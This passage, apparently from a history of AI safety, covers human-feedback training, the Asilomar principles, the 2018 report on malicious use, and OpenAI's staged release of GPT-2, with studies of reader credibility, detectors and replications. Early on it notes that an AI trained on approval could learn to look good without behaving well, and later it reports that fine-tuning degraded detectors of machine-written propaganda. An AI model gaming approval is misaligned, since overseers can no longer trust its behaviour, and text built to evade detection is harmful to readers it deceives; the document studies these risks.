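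The method made oversight far cheaper because people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did. Five thousand comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari game. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Training AI on human feedback can prevent loss of control only if the person giving the feedback can tell good behaviour from bad. That is easy with a backflip but may be impossible with a plan drawn up by a system much more intelligent than the person judging it. A system that learns to win approval could also learn to look good without behaving well. Christiano and colleagues presented the method as a way of extending reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals nobody could write down, so it made AI more useful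 as well as easier to direct. Someone worried about a race to AGI could reasonably see that added usefulness as a drawback.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large conference, at Asilomar, where Horvitz's colleagues had dismissed the intelligence explosion in 2009. According to Conn's programme, the 2017 conference devoted a whole afternoon to superintelligence. Legg gave a talk, and Hassabis and Musk sat on the same panel. Altman, Sutskever, LeCun and Larry Page also attended. Musk and Tallinn were among the sponsors.

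The Future of Life Institute wanted a statement of what the participants at its Asilomar conference agreed on. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers collected ideas from existing reports, surveyed the participants before they arrived, and had small groups revise the draft at the conference. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported.

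The 2015 open letter had avoided the word "risk", but the twenty-first of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Other principles call for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and for developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. OpenAI raised the concern about cutting corners again in its Charter fifteen months later. None of the Asilomar principles included a means of enforcement.

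Signers of the Asilomar AI Principles included Hawking, Bengio, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, and Musk, who was still on OpenAI's board. The principles eventually had 5,720 signers, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, according to a California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023).

The signers agreed on less than these numbers suggest, because the word "expected" left room for very different estimates of the risk. Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a signer who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand would have to plan as if for 7.5 million deaths, while one who put it at one in a billion would have to plan as if for seven or eight. Both could sign the principle in good faith, though the first would want a vast research programme and the second almost nothing.

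Some signers had doubts about more than the numbers. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He saw this as a distraction from job losses and other nearer problems. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied in effect that computer scientists often design for the worst case, as they do in cryptography, and that preparing for very capable AI would do no harm if it never came. But preparing for it takes people and money away from the problems that worried Weld.

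Weld also said he was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself. *Concrete Problems* had listed this kind of misuse as a separate subject and left it to others.

### Misuse and the case for publishing less

A month after Asilomar, experts on AI safety, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss deliberate misuse of AI. The workshop led to a report a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report covered only technology that already existed, at least in the laboratory, or was plausible within five years. It left out superhuman AI and races in which competing developers neglect safety, although it called such dangers real and urgent. It therefore warned about people with harmful aims rather than about extinction.

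They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They divided the threats into three classes:

- Digital threats include automated hacking and spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. Such messages work better than mass spam but take time to write, and AI could remove the need to choose between quality and quantity.
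- Physical threats include attacks with autonomous drones, perhaps thousands at once, and the hijacking of machines such as self-driving cars.
- Political threats include mass surveillance, faked videos and propaganda aimed at particular people. They would be worst under authoritarian governments but could also damage public debate in democracies.

A year before GPT-2, Brundage and colleagues wrote that synthetic text, like synthetic images and audio, could help people impersonate others online or sway public opinion through social media.

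"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the people affected when they foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience in dealing with misuse, such as computer security, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

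The most consequential part of the report was a list of questions for further research on openness. AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code, which helped others, including criminals, to build on them. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay publishing a result or to withhold it. They suggested that researchers might assess the risks before publishing work in sensitive areas, share some results only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system over the internet without giving them its technical details.

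Alexander's 2015 argument against openness depended on superintelligence. The new argument required only a useful program and someone willing to abuse it, so it applied to systems that laboratories were about to build.

Computer security provided the main precedent for delaying publication. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software often tells the manufacturer first and publishes only after there has been time to fix it. The comparison holds where a fix exists. Delay helps less with a program that writes convincing lies, because no single manufacturer can stop readers from believing them. It might still give other people time to build tools that detect such text, or to warn the public.

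Brundage and colleagues asked for discussion of openness but did not propose a rule. They doubted that restricting code could stop every malicious user, since well-funded attackers could steal it, but thought that a combination of measures could reduce the danger from less capable attackers. They also warned laboratories not to use the risk of misuse as a pretext for secrecy that protected their commercial position, and said that anyone who adopted new restrictions should explain the reasons publicly.

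Three of the 26 authors later worked on GPT-2 or its release. Amodei and Jack Clark were already at OpenAI when the report came out, and Miles Brundage, its first author, left Oxford to join them later in 2018.

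## What did OpenAI withhold in 2019, and what did it learn?

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result. OpenAI tried this on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of coherent English on almost any subject. It said it would not release the full version because people might misuse it. It then released larger and larger versions, and published the full one in November.

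### A program that continues text

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 words and word fragments. To write, it picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and predicts again. The predictions depend on about 1.5 billion parameters, which are adjustable numbers in a neural network. Training runs the program on real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The trained values are called weights, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the program.

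*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or funny. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, OpenAI had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous language model, GPT, and trained on more than ten times as much data.

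OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text. But web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a program that predicts such pages well must learn a little about answering and summarizing. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", at the end of a news article and let GPT-2 continue. To get a translation, they gave it several pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new English sentence and another equals sign.

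The results were very uneven. GPT-2 beat the previous best score on seven of eight standard tests of prediction without having trained on the material for any of them. In one test, the program must predict the last word of a passage, which requires keeping track of the earlier sentences. Researchers measure performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the program is choosing among. The previous best was 99.8 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2.

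GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right. Radford and colleagues concluded that for practical purposes GPT-2's performance on such tasks was "still far from use-able".

GPT-2 was much better at prose. For its best-known sample, someone at OpenAI typed in two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them in the style of a news report. RStudio's *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* (2019) reprints the opening, which includes the line "These four-horned, silver-white unicorns were previously unknown to science." The grammar and tone are right, but a unicorn has only one horn. OpenAI labelled the sample as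 machine-written and noted that it had taken ten tries.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. The model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason or described fires burning under water.

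Whether a success rate of one half is good enough depends on who is using the program. Someone who generates ten samples and keeps the best has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one that is reasonable (1 − 0.5^10), and would still have a 65 per cent chance if the success rate were one in ten. But a spammer who sends thousands of messages without reading them would send the failures too.

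### What OpenAI held back

In February OpenAI published the research paper, the smallest of four versions of the model, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training text, the training code, and the weights of the three larger versions.

Without the weights, nobody outside OpenAI could download the full GPT-2 and run it. Anyone who wanted to build a copy had to redo more of the work because OpenAI had also withheld the training text and code. But the paper described the network's design and how Radford and colleagues had chosen the web pages, so a skilled group with enough computing power could still build one. OpenAI acknowledged this. It could expect at most a delay, which it hoped would limit the number of organisations that copied GPT-2 at first and give researchers more time to discuss what such programs might do.

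OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to think carefully about publication norms, or shared expectations about what to release, when and to whom. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

### The grounds for withholding it

OpenAI listed four ways in which people might use a system like GPT-2 for malicious purposes:

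- to generate misleading news articles
- to impersonate others online
- to automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- to automate spam and phishing messages

People already did all four by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a program that writes fluent text would lower the cost by letting one person do the work of many. It summed up the danger as "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". These are all risks of misuse, and the report on malicious use had covered most of them a year earlier. OpenAI did not give extinction or loss of control as a reason for withholding GPT-2.

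OpenAI linked GPT-2 to the older fear by quoting its Charter, which said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It described GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns", and expected them to grow. Because the Charter was about AGI, OpenAI was presenting a dispute over fake news as the first of a series of decisions that might eventually involve something far more dangerous. Sutskever, one of the seven people who signed the post, had privately told Musk in 2016 to expect OpenAI to publish less.

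Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the connection more directly six months later. If researchers succeeded in building AGI, he said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. Since there might not be any from within AI, OpenAI was creating one. Practising makes some sense, because a laboratory that has never held anything back may well find it hard to start when the stakes are highest. But OpenAI practised keeping a working program away from other people, which is little preparation for handling a system that its own builders can't control.

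### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released the four versions in order of size:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Count first reported | Share of the full model |
|--|--|--|--|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.558 billion | 1.542 billion | 100% |

The counts differ because OpenAI made an error in its first posts and paper, which it later corrected. The date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

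The February announcement did not mention any further releases. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update below the original post. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The pauses between releases were meant to let people examine each model, discuss its effects on society and see what happened after its release. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's position. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final account, describes staged release as the process it chose in February, which makes the plan sound older than the announcement suggests.

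In May OpenAI listed some of the factors it had weighed before releasing the second model:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text out of each size
- how much a person had to help
- how likely others were to build and publish something similar, and how soon
- evidence of how people were using the smaller model, and experts' guesses about uses nobody could see
- demonstrations of what was possible, such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews to order
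- the demand for the model for good purposes
- advice from experts and from people whom the release might affect

OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest model but substantially less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar.

These considerations were sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each one or what result would make it stop. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third model, might change its plan to release the fourth, but again didn't say what kind of finding would be enough. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for a more principled method.

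Any staged release can also miss dangers that appear only in larger models. Spammers may ignore a small model because its text is too clumsy, but still use a larger one that writes well. The method works best when the danger grows gradually with size, so that an early stage gives some warning of the next.

### Access for outside researchers

OpenAI also gave outside groups early access to the larger models, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on statistical methods for detecting its output.

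Each partner either signed a non-commercial agreement to use the model or received a secure way to generate text with it. Under the standard terms, which Solaiman and colleagues summarized in print, a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was significantly limited.

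The review was meant to prevent papers on the misuse of GPT-2 from helping people to misuse it. But it also let OpenAI veto research into the dangers of its own product, and an organisation under pressure could interpret "safety grounds" too broadly. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI abused this power, and the report included some unwelcome findings. The arrangement was hard to extend to many researchers, because each agreement took a long negotiation and every extra partner made a leak more likely. In May OpenAI had also published text generated by all four models, about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, which anyone could study without an agreement.

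Solaiman and colleagues gave results from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Oregon or Texas.

### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. In their earlier work, they gave the models the opening of a real New York Times article and had each write 20 continuations. They then picked the three or four most readable, as someone running a propaganda campaign might. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged such stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. In the fuller results from Solaiman and colleagues, about 66 per cent of readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the two larger models, the figure was about 75 per cent, which was statistically similar to that for the real articles.

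OpenAI said in August that these results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement.

The follow-up, dated October, no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, so a story rated 3 on every question would score 7.

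| Model | Mean credibility score |
|--|--|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The gap between the two smaller models was statistically significant, but the gap between the two larger ones was not. The largest model's advantage was mainly in its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

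The readers' comments help to explain the scores. Several readers noticed contradictions, and one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Others praised the research or the quotations. Readers who spotted errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the story had no human author.

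OpenAI wrote in November that the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made it "more inclined" to release the full model. This is a reasonable argument for the last step, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public, but the same reasoning applied at every step could justify a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The lack of a statistically significant difference is also weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers.

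The survey had other limits. Every story began with the same sentence about North Korea, so the results may not hold for other subjects. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, so differences between the groups of readers could have affected the scores. They also measured whether a story seemed credible on a single reading, not whether it would change anyone's mind or whether a propagandist would use the program.

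### Could anyone detect it?

OpenAI trained programs called detectors to distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing. A simple detector that looked only at the words and word pairs in a text was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 93 and 97 per cent when GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely options, which makes its writing more predictable. OpenAI's best detector, built on another company's language model, was right about 95 per cent of the time for the largest model.

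Most text online in 2019 came from people, so a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time could still flag more human writing than machine writing. Suppose a website has a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1 per cent of them, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of both human and machine-written posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the share would be 91 per cent. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, and concluded that detectors would have to be used alongside human judgement and other evidence, such as how quickly an account posts.

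Opponents could also do more to evade detection than the tests allowed for. Detectors were less accurate on short texts, and passed 90 per cent accuracy only at about 70 words, longer than many social media posts. An opponent could also fine-tune GPT-2, which means training it further on a narrower collection of text. One of OpenAI's weaker detectors was 83 to 85 per cent accurate on ordinary output, but only 76 per cent accurate when GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

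The Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda that mostly matched a chosen ideology. They also found that fine-tuning greatly reduced the accuracy of an existing detector, Grover, although Grover still almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. They argued that even if Grover flagged only 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect a language model. That inference holds only if false alarms are much rarer than that. Their work showed that the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or that the text would win recruits. They had not yet run their planned survey of whether readers could tell the generated text from real propaganda.

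Detectors trained on a large model's output worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's output did worse on text from larger ones. Anyone who built defences using only the early releases would therefore have been poorly prepared for text from the full model. OpenAI had reduced this problem by publishing samples from all four model sizes in May, six months before it released the full model. Sharing these samples may have helped detection research more than releasing the models in order of size.

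People could also get better at spotting machine-written passages. Solaiman and colleagues described a tool, built by other researchers, that highlights unexpected words in a text. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54 to 72 per cent.

### What the model had picked up from the web

OpenAI's announcement had mentioned biased language as well as deception. To look for bias, Solaiman and colleagues gave the two largest models the start of a sentence, such as "The criminal was", collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them by hand. Most of the criminals in the continuations were men. Male victims had usually been shot or beaten, while female victims had more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. GPT-2 tended to continue sentences about God with Christian material. When the researchers typed a sentence in Bangla about eating two bananas a day, the 774-million-parameter model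 mostly replied in unrelated English or in strings of characters that weren't words.

Some of these patterns resemble American crime statistics, and all of them probably come partly from the web pages in the training text. The researchers called the tests preliminary and had no standard method to follow. They found no statistically significant difference between the two models except in language, where the larger one produced more Bangla, though much of it was still gibberish. But with only 100 continuations per model, the tests could have missed a fairly large difference. When the true share is near one half, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two such samples can easily be chance. The tests also could not show whether the biases would harm anyone, because that depends on what people use the model for.

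### The search for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided those who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups. The least skilled had few resources and might be politically motivated or just curious. People with moderate programming skills could build a product such as a spam tool. The most capable were well-funded organisations with long-term aims, including those that work for governments.

OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and a small number of explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussions, which would mean that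 the warning about misuse had drawn the attention of some of the people OpenAI wanted to keep from using the model.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is fairly good evidence about unskilled users, because they tend to discuss their plans where others can read them, but poor evidence about governments and serious criminals, who don't. Solaiman and colleagues said so themselves, and added that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. For most of the nine months, the public also had only the smaller versions, which were less useful for any purpose, including misuse.

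The benefits were easier to see. Programmers had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completed code, Grammarly had used it to correct grammar, and others had used it for poetry, games and chatbots. Solaiman and colleagues expected the larger models to lead to more of these uses.

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other groups had published larger language models. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release mainly affected people with little or moderate skill, since better-equipped groups could build their own model.

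Solaiman and colleagues also found that OpenAI had made its February decision without knowing whether, or how soon, other laboratories would publish similar systems. Even afterwards, it could find out little about the progress of attempts to copy GPT-2, because researchers usually keep their results private until they publish. Since the effect of withholding a model depends on what everyone else does, Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to find ways to tell one another about unpublished work.

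## How was the GPT-2 decision received, and did the delay help?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Its announcement did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people who retell the story usually attribute those words to OpenAI.

### Who said "too dangerous to release"?

Headline writers almost immediately called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. In The Independent the day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the judgement to OpenAI, but all his quotations from OpenAI came from the announcement, and none of them includes that judgement. WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* used nearly the same words. TechCrunch's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*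 followed on 17 February, and the World Economic Forum's website carried a similar article by Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*. So many outlets covered the story within a few days that it is hard to say who used the phrase first.

The reports were often more measured than their headlines. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* began by calling GPT-2 "too dangerous for public consumption", then quoted The Guardian's milder explanation that OpenAI wanted more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI's representatives also said they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web complained that reporters had become "a mouthpiece for nobody's message" and predicted that the public would keep believing the headlines.

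The phrase "too dangerous to release" has some basis, since OpenAI did hold the program back for fear of harm, but it overstates how sure OpenAI was. People often take precautions against harm they think unlikely, and OpenAI had said it was not sure the decision was right.

It also leaves out what the danger was. OpenAI had warned about misuse such as spam and fake news, but some headlines suggested a threat to humanity. The Guardian published an article called *AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse*. *Ovid's Unicorns*, a post by the law firm Linklaters, quotes another headline about an AI "so powerful that it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

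By November 2019 The Next Web was itself using the phrase in a headline about the final release. In April 2026 a Hacker News user reposted an old Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026). Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?*, an article about a much newer system, opened by saying that OpenAI had "initially declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to be released".

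### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many language researchers saw the decision as advertising. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" and its animation of dancing text. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Lipton (2019) wrote that "the world promptly lost its mind" in response. He asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model and why any of this was news. Several well-known researchers joked about the decision, while Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, led what Lipton called "a more earnest castigation" and accused OpenAI of hype.

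The best account of this quarrel is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane argues that it is hard for a laboratory to call its work dangerous without also claiming that the work is new. University researchers already resented company laboratories for marketing their papers well and getting more than their share of citations, so they took OpenAI's warning as a claim for credit.

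One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous best, "So it's dangerous now." The figure was right (the score had fallen from 18.3 to about 17.5), but the joke relied on a test where GPT-2 had improved very little. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in the online magazine The Gradient. His article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), cited GPT-2's much larger improvement at predicting a passage's last word. He added that the previous record-holder had been trained specifically on the Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 had not. He accepted that most of the gain came from more data and computing power rather than a new idea, but thought it worth knowing what those could do.

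Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who saw nothing new were missing the point. He had warned for some time that people might misuse language models, but the public had paid no attention until OpenAI showed them one that worked, and every layperson he had spoken to was stunned.

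OpenAI's order of access is harder to defend, because it let some journalists try GPT-2 before outside researchers could study it. WIRED later recalled "playing with" the withheld model, which had written about connections between Hillary Clinton and George Soros. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to this order but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up is also risky. Reporters could describe a striking sample, but they could not test how often GPT-2 produced one or whether a detector would catch it. OpenAI found university partners to study such questions only after the news stories had appeared.

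Shevlane's interviews give some evidence about OpenAI's motives. A senior member, whom he calls Cameron, remembered being in an airport around December 2018 or January 2019, generating fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and realising how good the program had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken, and many colleagues were alarmed. People had already told him not to release the program before the American elections in November. But he also said that withholding it was "a symbolic thing", a chance to take a stance. In January 2019, a blog post by Google researchers listed generating "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and his reaction was, "We should try and frame this."

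The sceptics were therefore right that OpenAI wanted attention. Cameron was speaking after the row and had reason to defend the decision, but he is unlikely to have invented the remark about framing, since it supports the critics. His account of the airport and the elections suggests that the worry was also genuine. OpenAI seems to have wanted publicity partly for the idea that laboratories should sometimes publish less, but the model got far more publicity than that idea did.

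### What secrecy cost other researchers

Zelikman was answering *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article by Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford. Zhang (2019) argued that AI had moved quickly because researchers could build on each other's code instead of starting again, and that if a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. He also argued that published code lets people check extraordinary claims. He accepted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, but only because it had earned its reputation with earlier open work. Another laboratory, he warned, might lie.

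Howard worried that organisations too small to build a copy of the model could not use it or learn its limits, and he thought people needed to understand such tools before they could make sensible decisions about them. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, partly agreed. In a comment that Zelikman quotes, he said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built something wonderful on GPT-2. He still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly, and said that people who at first favoured release tended to soften their position once they had considered the dangers.

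Zelikman proposed giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, for well-defined research. OpenAI's partnerships did roughly this, but for only a few groups. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI prioritized preventing the model's spread whenever that conflicted with giving researchers access. Research continued, since anyone could read the paper and download the smallest version, but for months outsiders had to take the largest model's results on trust.

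### The comparison with Photoshop

Zhang also made the more ambitious argument that secrecy is the wrong defence against this kind of technology. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked video. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anybody from fallout, so governments must restrict the materials and the knowledge. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his executed enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later made this easy enough for a schoolchild, but society survived because everyone had heard of it.

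Zhang thought GPT-2 was not good enough to be a threat, since none of OpenAI's samples looked ready for a propagandist to use. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen the unicorn story partly because readers of a story about English-speaking unicorns would forgive nonsense that they would notice elsewhere. He had also judged GPT-2's unselected output to be much worse than the selected samples, but Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page. Zhang corrected his article and conceded that the actual unselected samples were much closer to the selected stories.

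Zelikman replied that writing differs from photography because people have always told each other about the world mainly in words. He was most concerned about astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Fake comments in favour of repealing American net-neutrality rules were detectable because they followed almost the same template. A person can avoid this by writing each comment afresh, but that is slow and expensive. A program like GPT-2 could write thousands of different short comments on any side of any question. Their length would also avoid GPT-2's main weakness, which was staying consistent over several paragraphs.

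He then considered how people might live with such text. Websites could check that every user was a real person, but at the time only about 0.1 per cent of Twitter's users had verified accounts, and many people value anonymity. Users could trust only their friends, but that would make public forums useless. Or they could write messages too long and complicated for a machine to match, though this would work only until the machines improved.

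Zelikman has the stronger argument. A reader who knows that Photoshop exists may doubt a photograph of a president riding a bear, because the scene is unlikely. But a stranger's comment on a tax bill is plausible, so the same reader can protect himself only by doubting real comments too. Zhang's argument also supports telling the public about GPT-2 more than it supports releasing the model, and OpenAI had told the public. Zhang answered that open code reaches people who never read a research blog. A website of computer-generated faces, built on published code, had recently become very popular.

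Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about what to do than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date for releasing GPT-2. Zelikman would have considered a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem before the delay ended. He expected a copy to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did.

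### How much time could secrecy buy?

Howard estimated what it would cost to copy GPT-2. OpenAI's earlier model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. He assumed that better software and longer training would cancel out, so a copy would need 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented servers with eight processors each for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost about $53,000. Mistakes might double the bill to around $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

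Howard concluded from this that nobody was likely to produce a copy for at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. He did not want AI researchers to start thinking that zero-day threats were acceptable. In computer security, a zero-day is an attack on a flaw that defenders have had no days to fix. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a government that wants to influence a foreign election, and $100,000 is very little to such a government. Secrecy would barely slow it down, and would keep the model from the many people who might build defences. Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know," about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

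Other defenders cared more about the example the decision set than about GPT-2 itself. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), thought the episode had a crucial lesson for machine-learning researchers about dealing with misuse. Zelikman called it a good "toy example" and said that the field should not wait for Skynet before asking such questions. In August, Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might give later projects an option. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had by then held back a model in much the same way, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

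### The copies

OpenAI's plan depended on other groups, since anyone able to build a similar model could give it away. By August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full GPT-2, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter's summary of its report, and some of them had also chosen a staged release. These are the models from 2019 that tested the plan most directly:

| Model | Builders | First announced | What they released |
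|--|--|--|--|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | Code, detectors and small generators; the largest generator in September |
| Leahy's copy | Connor Leahy | June | Nothing, after he changed his mind |
| OpenGPT-2 | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen | August | The full model |
| Megatron | Nvidia | August | Training code but not the model |
| CTRL | Salesforce | September | The full model |

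Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They trained it on news articles along with details such as headlines and web addresses, so a user could type in a headline and get a matching article, which was harder with GPT-2. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team then adapted Grover into a detector, reasoning that a model trained to generate such text would be well placed to recognise its own output.

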